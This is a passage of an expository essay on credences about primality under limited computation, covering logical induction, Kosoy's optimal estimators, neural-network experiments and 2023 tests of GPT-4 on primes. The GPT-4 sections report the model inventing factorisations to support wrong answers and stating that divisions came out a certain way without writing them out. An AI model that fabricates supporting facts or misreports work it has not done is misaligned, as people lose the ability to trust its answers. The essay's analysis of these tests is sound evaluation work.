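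The same is true of any sequence of numbers that keeps growing, not just the Fermat numbers. The density of primes near N is 1/ln N, which tends to 0 along such a sequence, so a theorem about vanishing differences can't be used to distinguish it from 0.

The criterion is stricter than the theorems, but the extra strictness doesn't favour the density. Suppose the price of "Fₙ is prime" on day n is always exactly 0. A trader can then collect a free share every day without risk. Exploitation is judged over every labelling of sentences as true or false that the published proofs haven't ruled out, so a share can count as $1 until its number is proved composite. The usual proof that a Fermat number is composite gives a factor and checks it with about n squarings of numbers more than n binary digits long, which takes far more than n characters. The unsettled shares therefore accumulate without limit,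 and the trader exploits the market.

A market that always charges the density, 1/ln Fₙ, still isn't a logical inductor. A trader who buys one share a day from day 1 pays 1/ln F₁ + 1/ln F₂ + …, or about $1.33 over all time. The trader can never lose more than that, while the highest possible value of its unsettled shares keeps growing. To prevent this, the daily prices must add up to infinity, as prices of 1/n do.

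| Price of "Fₙ is prime" on day n | At n = 33 | Approaches 0? | Total over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1/ln Fₙ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | yes | 1.33 |
| 1/n | 3.0% | yes | infinite |

The trader may never be paid, because if no more Fermat primes exist, all its later shares end up worthless. In that case it exploits the market only because the theory counts a share as worth up to $1 until its sentence is refuted. This rule is useful elsewhere, since it guarantees that the price of a sentence the axioms can neither prove nor refute never settles at 0, but for Fermat numbers it produces worse credences than the density does.

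Under the log score from the first section, a forecaster who always answers 1/ln Fₙ has a total penalty of about 0.09 for the Fermat numbers from F₅ onwards, if they are all composite. The penalty for a credence p in a false statement is at least p, so any forecaster whose credences add up to infinity would have an infinite total penalty.

The conflict arises for any sequence of numbers whose digit counts outgrow every polynomial. Once the number for day n has more than n² digits, the density of primes near it is below 1/(2n²), so the densities have a finite sum. If the number of unsettled sentences in such a sequence grows without bound, a trader like the one with the $1.33 budget can exploit a reasoner that uses the density as its credence. In Cramér's random model, the finite sum also means that the sequence almost certainly contains only finitely many primes, so every number after some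 point is composite.

### How a middling credence can return

A logical inductor gives credences well away from 0 and 1 to sentences whose truth is unpredictable, provided the share of true ones doesn't shrink to 0. Primality claims can form such a sequence. For example, let q be the smallest prime above 2^(2ⁿ), and let Nₙ be q if the digit of π in position Ack(n, n) is even, and q + 1 if it is odd. Since q + 1 is even and therefore composite, "Nₙ is prime" is true exactly when the digit is even. If the digits are unpredictable, the inductor's credence in this sentence on day n approaches 50%, although the density of primes near Nₙ is almost 0.

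The primes don't affect that 50%. All the uncertainty is about π, so replacing q and q + 1 with 7 and 8 would give the same probability.

The density does matter if each number is instead the seven digits of π starting at position Ack(n, n). Of the ten million possible blocks, 664,579 are prime. If the digits are unpredictable and every block is equally common, the credence that the block is prime approaches 6.65%. This is close to the position of someone who knows that a car has a seven-digit plate but can't see it. The credence doesn't decline to 0 as n grows, because the numbers never get longer, and it doesn't approach 0 or 1 for individual blocks, because no trader can compute which number it is.

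The prices also come to reflect small divisors, by the version of the theorem that lets the frequency vary. Suppose we keep the first six digits of the block and replace the seventh with the last digit of n. When n ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, about 16.6% of the possible numbers are prime. On other days, at most one in a million is. The prices approach these two frequencies on the corresponding days. The 16.6% is the earlier 6.65% multiplied by 2 and 5/4, the factors for ruling out divisibility by 2 and 5.

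Weakening the traders can also bring back a middling credence. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their method doesn't have to use polynomial-time traders. A market built only from linear-time traders, for example, would be "dumber" but would take less computation to run. Suppose the seven digits of π start at position n³ instead of Ack(n, n). A polynomial-time trader can compute π that far on day n, so an ordinary logical inductor's price goes to 0 or 1. No known method lets a linear-time trader do this, so one would expect a market of linear-time traders to settle near 6.65%.

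That expectation hasn't been proved. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that a market of linear-time traders would lose some of the properties they prove. Their proof of the pseudorandomness theorem uses a trader that has to check which of its shares the deductive process has settled, and the check they describe takes quadratic time.

Limiting logical induction to weaker traders isn't enough to justify 1/ln n as the price of "n is prime" on day n. A linear-time trader can still test whether n is prime, since trying every divisor up to √n takes far fewer than n steps when n is large. Even if the traders were too weak to do this, 1/ln n tends to 0, so the pseudorandomness theorem would be equally consistent with a price of 0.

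### No guarantee for any particular number

An informal explanation of the pseudorandomness theorem uses the number 67,867,967 as an example. Someone rules out a few small divisors, stops, and gives as the probability the density of primes among nearby numbers without those divisors. After ruling out 2, 3 and 5, this is 20.8%.

This is good advice for the person who got bored, but the theorem doesn't support it. By day 67,867,967 the traders have had time to try every divisor up to 8,238, so the sentence belongs to a sequence whose prices approach the truth. The traders' computing time grows with n, while the bored person's is small and fixed.

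The theorems also don't constrain the probability given to any single number. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A market could set every price to 0 on day 23, or give every number below 10¹⁰⁰ a 99% chance of being prime for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, and still satisfy the criterion. The prices could therefore be wrong for every number that a person will ever ask about.

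There is no general way to know when that period ends. Suppose a program could name, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. Then one could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. Either a proof would turn up, or the price would be too low for some margin after the named day, which would show that no proof exists. But no program can decide provability for all sentences of arithmetic, so the supposed program cannot exist.

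This argument doesn't rule out a known date by which credences about primality converge, because a program can always decide whether a number is prime. But the paper gives no rate of convergence for primality either. In its algorithm, a trader's influence depends on its place in the list of all traders. A trader in place 1,000 starts with a weight of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so even if it tests divisors perfectly, it may need a very long time to win enough to move the prices.

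Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They also note that there is no obvious way to direct a logical inductor to a particular question, which matters to a bettor with one number and a few seconds. The algorithm works through its list of traders day after day, and it can't put off the other sentences to spend its time on that number.

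## What is the best estimate possible within a fixed amount of computation?

Kosoy uses the licence-plate bet to introduce a theory that, unlike logical induction, starts from the question a bettor wants answered. Kosoy fixes a type of question, such as "is x prime?", and a probability distribution over the inputs x. The best credences are those whose expected squared error no fast program can noticeably improve on.

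### The lowest error a fast program can reach

Before giving the definition, Kosoy considers a case with no limit on computation. Someone draws x from a known distribution and tells a forecaster only a feature of it, m(x). The forecaster has to estimate f(x). The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of f over all inputs that share that feature.

For the licence plate, let x be a random integer near 7.6 million, let f(x) be 1 if x is prime and 0 if it isn't, and let m(x) be the remainders when x is divided by 2, 3 and 5. The best estimate of f(x) given m(x) is 0 if any remainder is 0, and 23.7% otherwise. So the sieve-adjusted density is provably the best credence for a forecaster who sees only those three remainders.

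A bounded reasoner sees all of x but doesn't have time to use it, so Kosoy replaces the limit on information with a limit on running time. For each size k, let Dₖ be a distribution over inputs, such as all k-bit numbers with equal probability. Let P(k, x) be a program that runs in time polynomial in k. It is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every other such program Q,

E[(P(k, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

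where both averages are over inputs x from Dₖ. The allowance ε(k) has to be *negligible*, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other power of 1/k.

The allowance is necessary because a rival program can always store the right answers for a limited number of inputs. Because of it, the definition constrains estimates only in the long run, as the logical induction criterion does. A seven-digit plate number has at most 24 bits, and an estimator could be wrong about every number of that length and still be optimal.

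Some questions have an optimal estimate well away from 0 and 1. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose someone picks two random k-bit strings, x and y, and publishes y and g(x), where g is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. The published strings determine whether the number of positions where x and y both have a 1 is odd or even, but Kosoy proves that always giving "odd" a probability of 50% is an optimal estimator. Cryptographers generally believe that one-way functions exist, though nobody had proved it when Kosoy wrote.

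### Calibration and conditional credences

Suppose an optimal estimator gives a credence between A and B to a share α of the inputs. Kosoy proves that the proportion of those inputs for which the answer is "yes" lies between

A − √(ε/α) and B + √(ε/α).

For example, if α is 1% and ε is one in a million, then √(ε/α) is 1%. In that case, between 69% and 81% of the inputs with credences from 70% to 80% have the answer "yes".

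The proof uses the same idea as the traders in logical induction. If the estimator were too high by an average of b on a share α of the inputs, a rival program could subtract b from those credences and reduce the expected squared error by αb². No program can improve on an optimal estimator by more than ε, so b is at most √(ε/α). The rival program needs the value of b, so the theorem lets programs use a little *advice*, a string that may depend on the size k but not on the input x.

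The same argument works for any set of inputs that a fast program can recognise, so an optimal estimator is calibrated on every recognisable reference class that isn't too rare. The guarantee is useless for very rare classes, because α is in the denominator. Composites that an attacker builds to pass a primality test are such a small share of all numbers that an optimal estimator could be wrong about every one of them.

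Optimal estimators also obey rough versions of the laws of probability. If two properties exclude each other, the sum of their estimators is an optimal estimator for "one or the other". For conditional credences, let L be a set of inputs and consider three separate problems:

- P(L) estimates whether x is in L;
- P(f and L) estimates whether x is in L and f(x) is 1;
- P(f given L) estimates f(x) when x comes only from L.

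Kosoy proves that P(L) × P(f given L) is an optimal estimator for the second problem, and that P(f and L) / P(L) is one for the third. In ordinary probability theory, this ratio is the definition of conditional probability. Here the ratio and the conditional estimate solve different problems, so their agreement must be proved. The agreement gets looser as L gets rarer. If L contains 1% of the inputs, the allowance for error in the third problem is 100 times as large. Both theorems also assume a slightly stricter kind of optimality, in which no fast program can find a pattern in the estimator's errors.

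The ratio can give an answer even when x isn't in L. For example, suppose L is the set of products of exactly two primes, and the question is whether the smallest prime factor of x ends in 3. Someone who can't factor x can sensibly ask how likely this is if x is a product of two primes, even if x has five prime factors. A logically omniscient reasoner can't sensibly ask this, because a false assumption implies everything. Kosoy proves that such credences are well defined, up to a small average difference, if P(L) stays far enough above 0.

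### When an optimal estimator exists

Kosoy's first existence theorem covers every question of this kind and every distribution. It adds a second parameter, t, for the time available. There are finitely many programs of at most l bits, and one of them has the lowest expected squared error on Dₖ when it runs for t steps. The theorem's estimator receives that program as its advice and runs it. In symbols, the advice is

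a(k, t) = the program a of at most l bits that minimises E[(aₜ(x) − f(x))²],

where aₜ(x) is the output of a on x after t steps. The limit l can grow as slowly as the logarithm of k and t.

The most literal answer is the estimator with the lowest error within a time budget t, but an optimal estimator also has to nearly match rivals with polynomially more time. The lowest possible error can only fall as the budget rises from t to t², t⁴ and so on, and it can't go below 0, so it can't fall by much at every step. It can still fall by much at some steps, so the theorem lets rivals do better by an amount ε(k, t) that need not be negligible. For each k, the sum of ε(k, t)/(t log t) over all t from 2 upwards must be at most a constant times log log p(k), for some polynomial p. The sum of 1/(t log t) is infinite, so ε can't stay large forever as t grows. It can still be large for particular values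 of t, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimator is good for a bettor with exactly ten seconds.

The theorem also doesn't give a practical way to find the advice. Kosoy suggests thinking of such estimators as fast programs that need slow preparation. For some questions, no program can do the preparation.

The second theorem removes this problem for questions where a fast program can generate random inputs together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. The estimator generates l⁴ examples, runs every program of at most l bits on them for t steps, and adds up each program's squared errors. It then applies the program with the smallest total to x. It needs no advice beyond what the generator uses. Because l grows logarithmically, the number of programs grows polynomially, but the method is still far too slow to use. With l = 30, it would run more than a billion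 programs on 810,000 examples each.

Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ little on average. So if one exists, the estimates a reasoner should aim for are nearly unique once we fix the question, the distribution and the class of programs.

### How this differs from logical induction

Logical induction constrains averages over the sentences that come up day after day, and its theorems cover many reference classes at once. Kosoy averages over inputs of one size, drawn from a distribution fixed beforehand, so the reference class is part of the definition. An optimal estimator remains optimal if the class changes a little. For example, one that is optimal for all k-bit numbers is also optimal for the odd ones, though with twice the error allowance.

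The two theories differ when each size has only one question. Take the sentence "the digit of π in position Ack(k, k) is a 7", for which a logical inductor's price approaches 10% if the digits are unpredictable. The programs that Kosoy's optimal estimator must match include one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. For each k, one of these two has an error of exactly 0. An estimator that answers 10% has an error of 0.01 whenever the digit isn't a 7, so it does worse than the program that always answers 0. To match both programs, an estimator would have to be nearly right about every digit. So no optimal estimator exists without advice, unless a fast program can find the digits. In Kosoy's theory, a credence of 10% makes sense only for a question drawn from many of the same size.

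Logical induction also assigns probabilities to statements that belong to no obvious distribution of similar questions, such as "there are no odd perfect numbers".

### Why primes need a smaller budget

AKS determines in time polynomial in k whether a k-bit number is prime, so its expected squared error is 0. An optimal polynomial-time estimator must therefore give nearly all numbers a credence very close to 0 or 1. Kosoy acknowledges in a footnote that, for this reason, the framework can't formalise the licence-plate bet. He suggests there that polynomial time could be replaced with a smaller class such as NC, but doesn't explore this in the paper. NC contains the problems that polynomially many parallel processors can solve in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input's length.

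NC algorithms can divide, so an estimator in this class could divide a k-bit number by every prime up to k² at the same time. For a 1,024-bit number, k² is about a million, and if none of these primes divides the number, Mertens' formula gives a credence of about one in 29 that it is prime. The Fermat and Miller–Rabin tests have no known NC version, because they use about k squarings and each squaring needs the result of the one before. If someone found an NC test for primes, the optimal credences would again be 0 and 1.

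Nobody has proved that the sieve-adjusted density is the best credence for any given computing budget. A proof would have to show that no program with the same budget does better, and computer scientists can rarely prove such limits. Kosoy expects the same difficulty with most explicit optimal estimators.

It is easy to prove that someone who can test only a fixed number of primes as divisors should choose the smallest ones. If the density of primes is d, the average Brier penalty after the checks is d(1 − d × the product of p/(p − 1) over the primes p tested). The smallest primes make that product largest and so make the penalty smallest.

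The sieve-adjusted density is also not the best credence when more computation is allowed. With the work of about 1,200 modular multiplications, a reasoner could divide a 1,024-bit number by every prime up to about 470,000. If none divides it, the credence that it is prime would be about one in 30. The same amount of work is enough to divide by the primes below 65,536 and run one Miller–Rabin round, and a number that passes both is almost certainly prime.

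The best estimate also depends on memory. A table of ten million bits could record whether each number of up to seven digits is prime, and a reasoner with that table should give a probability of 0 or 1 without doing any arithmetic.

Kosoy's definition does have one advantage over logical induction for large numbers. If a forecaster knows only that a number has k bits, always answering 0 has an expected squared error equal to the density d, while answering d has an error of d(1 − d). The difference is d², or about 2.1/k², which is not negligible in Kosoy's sense. Answering d is therefore better than answering 0 under this definition, whereas the theorems of logical induction can't be used to distinguish them.

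### What a network learns from remainders

Training a neural network is a rough practical version of Kosoy's search, since it adjusts one large program to reduce its errors on examples with known answers. Training isn't guaranteed to find the best program, but what a small network learns is some evidence of what modest computation can reveal about whether a number is prime.

In *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict whether a number is *squarefree*, meaning not divisible by any square above 1. For example, 30 is squarefree, but 12 isn't, because 4 divides it. About 60.79% of integers are squarefree, so always answering "squarefree" is right that often.

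A network that sees the digits of a number can do much better by learning to spot multiples of 4, 9 and 25, which gives about 96.7% accuracy. To test whether a network could learn something less obvious, Lowry-Duda hid those patterns by showing the networks only the remainders of each number n on division by the first 100 primes, 2 to 541. The remainder on division by 2, for example, doesn't show whether n is a multiple of 4. The networks had about ten million parameters and trained on 1.8 million random integers up to 10¹³.

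The best network predicted 70.64% of the test numbers correctly. It reached this accuracy after about 200,000 examples, and further training didn't help. Lowry-Duda's further experiments suggest that the network wasn't reconstructing n, even though the 100 remainders determine n completely. Networks with the same kind of input couldn't tell whether n was in the lower half of the range, and did poorly at finding its remainder on division by 4. Networks that saw remainders for the next hundred primes, 547 to 1,223, did no better than chance at predicting whether n was squarefree.

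A network given only the remainders of n on division by 2 and 3 correctly classified n as squarefree or not 70.1% of the time. Almost all of this accuracy comes from knowing whether n is even. Every even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number, so up to any large limit there are about half as many even ones as odd ones. About 81.1% of odd numbers are therefore squarefree, compared with 40.5% of even numbers. Answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right 70.3% of the time.

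Adding the remainder on division by 3 gives four cases:

| n | Share of integers | Chance of being squarefree |
|---|---|---|
| odd, not a multiple of 3 | 33.3% | 91.2% |
| odd multiple of 3 | 16.7% | 60.8% |
| even, not a multiple of 3 | 33.3% | 45.6% |
| multiple of 6 | 16.7% | 30.4% |

Learning whether 3 divides n doesn't change the best guess, which is still "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones, so the accuracy stays at 70.3%. The credences do improve. The average Brier score falls from 0.238 for someone who knows no remainders to 0.197 for someone who knows whether n is even, and to 0.184 for someone who also knows whether 3 divides it.

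The other 98 primes add very little accuracy. A multiple of p is also a multiple of p² one time in p, so the chance that n is squarefree is close to the product of 1 − 1/p over the small primes p that divide it. This chance is never above 1/2 for even numbers, and for odd numbers it falls below 1/2 only when several small primes divide n, as when 3, 5 and 7 all do. Lowry-Duda calculated that the best use of the first 25 primes gives an accuracy of 70.34%. The network scored 70.64% on 20,000 test numbers, and chance alone would typically move a score on that many numbers by about 0.3 points.

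The networks had learned frequencies, and their 81% for an odd number is the same kind of credence as the bettor's 23.7%. They weren't computing the answer from the remainders, though Lowry-Duda remarks that other mathematicians often looked for a way to do so when they heard of these results.

The networks did no better than the frequencies alone would allow on a harder task, predicting the *Möbius function*. This function is 0 if a number isn't squarefree, and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on whether it has an even or odd number of prime factors. The networks couldn't tell 1 from −1. Lowry-Duda ends with a challenge to train a model that can tell them apart more than 51% of the time, from inputs that are quick to compute.

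### A true-positive rate of 2.2%

Experiments on primes themselves seem to have gone much worse. In *Machine learning of the prime distribution*, Kolpakov and Rocke (2024) trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on the binary digits of 24-bit numbers. They reported a true-positive rate of 2.2%, which normally means that the model recognised 2.2% of the primes. They concluded that machine learning predicts primes no better than random guessing.

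Their table of results shows something different. Each entry is a share of all the test numbers:

| | Model's answer "composite" | Model's answer "prime" |
|---|---|---|
| Composite numbers | 63.6% | 30.0% |
| Prime numbers | 4.2% | 2.2% |

Primes make up 6.4% of the total, and the model correctly identified 35% of them (2.2% of the total). It also answered "prime" for 32% of the composites, so it could hardly tell the two apart. Answering "prime" whenever the last binary digit is 1 would have caught every prime except 2, with false alarms on 47% of the composites. A model that had learned this rule would have done better, so the result is mostly evidence about the training.

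Kolpakov and Rocke also report that the true-positive rate falls from 3.0% at 18 bits to 2.2% at 24 bits. It falls because primes get rarer. The share of primes that the model identified rose slightly, from 34% to 35%. *Neural Prime Sieves* (Kakkar, 2026) repeats the 2.2% figure as a true-positive rate.

A model with a low true-positive rate may still have learned something. Kolpakov and Rocke cite an earlier neural network by Yang-Hui He that recognised only about one prime in a thousand. Suppose a forecaster has ruled out divisibility by the ten primes up to 29 and answers "prime" only when the credence is above 50%. These checks multiply the density of primes among the remaining numbers by 6.33, so the credence is above 50% only for numbers below about 316,000. That range contains about 27,000 of the 1,077,871 primes below 2²⁴, so the forecaster recognises about 2.5% of them. The credences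 are still well calibrated, and their average Brier score is about 0.038, compared with 0.060 when using the density of primes alone.

More checks wouldn't help much with the largest of these numbers. Someone who has ruled out all 25 primes below 100 as factors of a number close to 2²⁴ should give just under 50% credence that it is prime, and so should still answer "composite". In Lowry-Duda's experiment, where the numbers go up to 10¹³, ruling out the first 100 primes gives a credence of only about 38% for the largest numbers.

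Kakkar's own network has an easier task. Its input is a known prime, described by its remainders on division by small numbers and its distance from the previous prime. The network estimates whether the prime belongs to each of seven families, such as *twin primes*, which differ by 2 from another prime. The remainders can sometimes rule out a family. For example, a large prime that leaves remainder 7 on division by 30 can't be a twin, because adding 2 gives a multiple of 3 and subtracting 2 gives a multiple of 5.

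Kakkar trained the network on primes between 10⁷ and 10⁹. Near 5 × 10⁸ it recognised 94% of twin primes and 81% of *isolated* primes, those that aren't twins. Near 10¹⁶ it recognised 53% of twins and 98% of isolated primes. Kakkar attributes the rise for isolated primes to a sharper boundary between the two kinds. But the rate for twins fell by far more, so the network was wrongly calling many more twins isolated. One would expect both changes if it simply called more primes isolated as they got larger.

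### Are the primes random?

Kolpakov and Rocke (2023), in *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI*, had already argued that machine learning must fail on primes. Their argument uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. They consider the string of N bits that has a 1 for each prime up to N and a 0 for every other number. They argue that this string is *algorithmically random*, meaning that no program much shorter than the string prints it, because it contains about N/ln N primes and each carries about ln N units of information.

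A short program disproves this. For N = 2²⁴, the string is 16.8 million bits long, but a program of fewer than 100 characters (800 bits) can print it by trying every possible divisor of every number.

The argument fails because it treats the primes as random draws. The average complexity of a string from a random process is close to the entropy of the process, but a particular string can be far simpler. The estimate is also too high for a random set. If each number up to 2²⁴ were "prime" independently with probability 6.4%, the string would need about 0.34 bits per number. Ruling out the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 would reduce that to about 0.21.

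In the 2024 paper, Kolpakov and Rocke concede that a program can list the primes. They give an upper bound of about N − log₂ N bits on the complexity of the primes up to 2ᴺ, and call the primes "somewhat compressible". But the string that marks which numbers up to 2ᴺ are prime has 2ᴺ bits, not N. For N = 24, that string has 16.8 million bits, while their bound is about 20 bits plus the length of a fixed program.

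Complexity measures only the length of a program, so a string with a short description could still look random to anyone with too little time to run the program. This kind of randomness is closer to the bounded reasoner's situation, and the pseudorandomness condition in logical induction describes it. The primes aren't random in this sense either, for anyone with polynomial time. They might be random for some much weaker class of programs, once small divisors are accounted for, but nobody has proved it.

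Networks can also find structure in factorisations without being given the numbers. Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, replaced each integer up to 10¹¹ with a code for the shape of its factorisation, so that every prime has the same code. They trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on the resulting sequence. It predicted about 40% of the codes correctly, well above the accuracy of a simpler statistical model, and did about as well on integers between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. It also treated runs of more than three squarefree numbers as unlikely. They are in fact impossible, because one of any four consecutive integers is a multiple of 4.

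A transformer can test exactly whether a number is prime, at least for small numbers. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) includes a design for one that finds the smallest prime factor of any number from 2 to 99,999. Its weights are calculated rather than learned in training. The first layer combines the digits into the number n. The network then has one unit for each of the 65 primes p up to 313, and each unit is active only if n/p is a whole number. Otherwise n/p is at least 1/313 away from a whole number, which is enough to switch the unit off. The network outputs the smallest active prime, or n itself if no unit is active, since n is then prime.

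## Which numbers should count as comparable when a language model is scored?

Kosoy's theory can identify a best estimate only for a specified distribution of numbers. A person who asks a chatbot "Is 17077 a prime number?" doesn't specify one, but researchers who score the answers have to, because they choose the other numbers in the test. In 2023, three tests of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 used different sets of numbers, and each set supported a different conclusion about the model.

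### Five hundred primes

The numbers in the first test came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), in which Zhang, Press and colleagues examined whether language models make false claims to support an answer they have already given. They asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 random primes between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. They used only primes, so that "yes" was always correct, because a model that wrongly answers "no" usually offers a factorisation, which anyone can check.

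GPT-4 was wrong about 374 of the 500. For example, it answered that 9677 is 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 answered that it doesn't. It rejected its own factors this way in 346 of the 374 cases. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced the errors from 374 to 37.

A set made only of primes suits that study, but it can't measure how well a model tells primes from composites, because a program that always prints "yes" would get every question right.

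Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reused the 500 primes to test whether OpenAI's updates had changed its models. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, asking each to think step by step before answering yes or no. In the first version of their paper, from July 2023, the test contained only the 500 primes. GPT-4 scored 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some publications then asked in their headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

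### Composites without small factors

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test contained no composites. They ran the same models on 500 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, each the product of two primes above 30, so that no model could get the answer from the last digit.

The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these composites prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were "equally awful" and mostly gave one fixed answer. On their view, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% because its fixed answer changed, and it had lost no skill. They distinguish between a model's capabilities, which come from a long and expensive first stage of training, and its behaviour, which companies often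 adjust by *fine-tuning*, a cheaper extra round of training.

The March transcripts support Narayanan and Kapoor. Asked about 19997, GPT-4 correctly listed every prime up to 139, then stated that none of them divides the number, without writing out any divisions. Its answer was right, since 19997 is prime. They admit that the line between running the algorithm and pretending to run it is unclear, because a model might state true results of divisions it hasn't written out.

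The reason the fixed answer changed is less certain. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI might have fine-tuned GPT-4 on fewer primes and more composites after March. The length of the answers suggests another explanation. GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average in March and 4 in June, usually just "No", although the prompt still asked for steps. Zhang and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 called 75% of their primes composite when it answered at once and 7% when it wrote steps. So the June update may have reversed the answers merely by stopping the model from writing steps.

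### Composites drawn at random

In the final version of their paper, from October 2023, Chen and colleagues kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites drawn uniformly from those between 1,000 and 20,000. On this set, GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The table gives each kind of answer as a percentage of the 1,000 questions.

| Version | Primes called prime | Primes called composite | Composites called composite | Composites called prime | No clear answer |
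|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 48.8 | 0.9 | 35.2 | 14.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4, June | 1.2 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 7.8 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 43.4 | 4.1 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 4.6 |

The June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" 98.7% of the time. (The paper prints 99.7%, but its figures, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%.) The March version of GPT-3.5 answered "prime" for 15% of the primes and 16% of the composites, so its answers gave almost no information about which numbers were prime.

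A simple rule explains nearly all of GPT-4's March score of 84.0%, which might otherwise look like evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. Of the 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, 67.4% end in an even digit or a 5. A program that answers "composite" for those and "prime" for everything else has an expected score of 83.7%. GPT-4 identified 70.4% of the composites, and chance could produce that difference from 67.4% in a sample of 500. Chen and colleagues' examples also fit the rule. GPT-4 was right about 16450 and 9175 but missed that 4323 is 3 × 1441.

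The same program would call every one of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime, which is almost what the March version of GPT-4 did. The two tests therefore support the same conclusion about what that version could do, but they differ in how often a number's last digit reveals the answer.

### The right credence under each design

Suppose a reasoner knows how the researchers chose their numbers and then sees 17077. The table gives the probability it should assign to "17077 is prime" before doing any arithmetic, and again after checking that none of the ten primes below 30 divides it. The last column gives the score of a program that always answers "composite". The top row is a hypothetical test on ordinary random integers.

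| How the researchers chose the numbers | Before any check | No divisor below 30 | Score for always answering "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from 1,000 to 20,000 | 11% | 70% | 89% |
| 500 primes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 500 primes, 500 products of two primes above 30 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 500 primes, 500 uniformly drawn composites | 50% | 95% | 50% |

The top row uses the earlier count for this range, in which 2,094 of the 19,001 integers are prime and 3,000, including all the primes, pass the ten checks. In Narayanan and Kapoor's set every number passes, so passing is no evidence that a number is prime. In the final version about 5.4% of the composites pass, or 27 of the 500, so 95% of the numbers that pass (500 of 527) are prime.

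These figures ignore where 17077 falls in the range. A reasoner who takes its size into account should answer 10% and 65% in the top row, as in the ladder of small divisors. Size also matters in Narayanan and Kapoor's set, because products of two primes above 30 become more common as numbers grow. If they drew evenly from the 906 such products in the range, the credence before any division should be about 43% for a number near 17,000 and nearly 80% for a number below 2,000.

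### Correcting for the base rate

A reasoner who has worked out a credence for ordinary integers doesn't have to start again for a test with a different *base rate*, the share of primes in the set. Bayes' theorem is simplest here in terms of odds:

odds of prime after a check = odds before × (chance that a prime passes ÷ chance that a composite passes).

Suppose that two sets differ only in their base rates, so that the primes in both are typical primes and the composites in both are typical composites. The fraction in brackets is then the same for both sets, and

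odds in the new set = odds in the old set × (base odds in the new set ÷ base odds in the old set).

The base odds that a uniformly drawn integer is prime are 2,094 to 16,907, or 1 to 8.07. In Chen and colleagues' final test the base odds are 1 to 1, so the correction for a number in that test multiplies its odds by 8.07. Once divisors below 30 are ruled out, the odds for a uniformly drawn integer are 2,094 to 906, or 2.31 to 1. Multiplying by 8.07 gives 18.7 to 1 for a number in the test, a credence of 94.9%.

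The same correction gives 94.9% for Narayanan and Kapoor's set, where the right answer is 50%. The base odds in their set are also 1 to 1, but every composite in it passes the ten checks, compared with 5.4% of composites in the general population. The fraction in brackets therefore falls from 18.7 to 1, and a formula that adjusts only the base rate doesn't account for that change.

The correction works again if the reasoner starts from the right population, the 3,000 survivors. Their base odds are 2.31 to 1, so changing the base odds to 1 to 1 divides the reasoner's odds by 2.31. Checks for prime factors above 30 then change the odds as usual. Between 16,000 and 18,000, 114 composites have no prime factor below 30, and only six of those have none up to 113. A reasoner at 50% who finds that no prime from 31 to 113 divides 17077 should therefore move to about 95%.

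The base rate of primes affects scores as much as it affects credences. Chen and colleagues drew their composites uniformly, so we can use their table to estimate how each model would have done on uniformly drawn integers by weighting its results on primes at 11% and on composites at 89%.

| Version | On the 500 primes | On the final 1,000 numbers | Estimate for uniform integers |
|---|---|---|---|
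| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 49.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 76.2% | 67.9% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50.0% | 89.0% |

On integers drawn uniformly, GPT-4 would have improved between March and June and GPT-3.5 would have got worse, the reverse of what both versions of the paper report. The difference comes from the choice of test numbers, since the models are the same in each column.

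The reliability of an individual answer also depends on which numbers are tested. When the March GPT-4 answered "prime" in the final test, it was right 77% of the time. On uniformly drawn integers, the same answer would be right about 29% of the time.

Always answering "composite" is reasonable. For an ordinary integer near 17077, it stays the better answer until the reasoner has ruled out every prime up to 13 as a factor. A yes-or-no test therefore gives the same mark to a reasoner that has ruled out only 2, 3, 5 and 7 and to one that never looked at the number, because both should answer "composite".

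### The reference class problem

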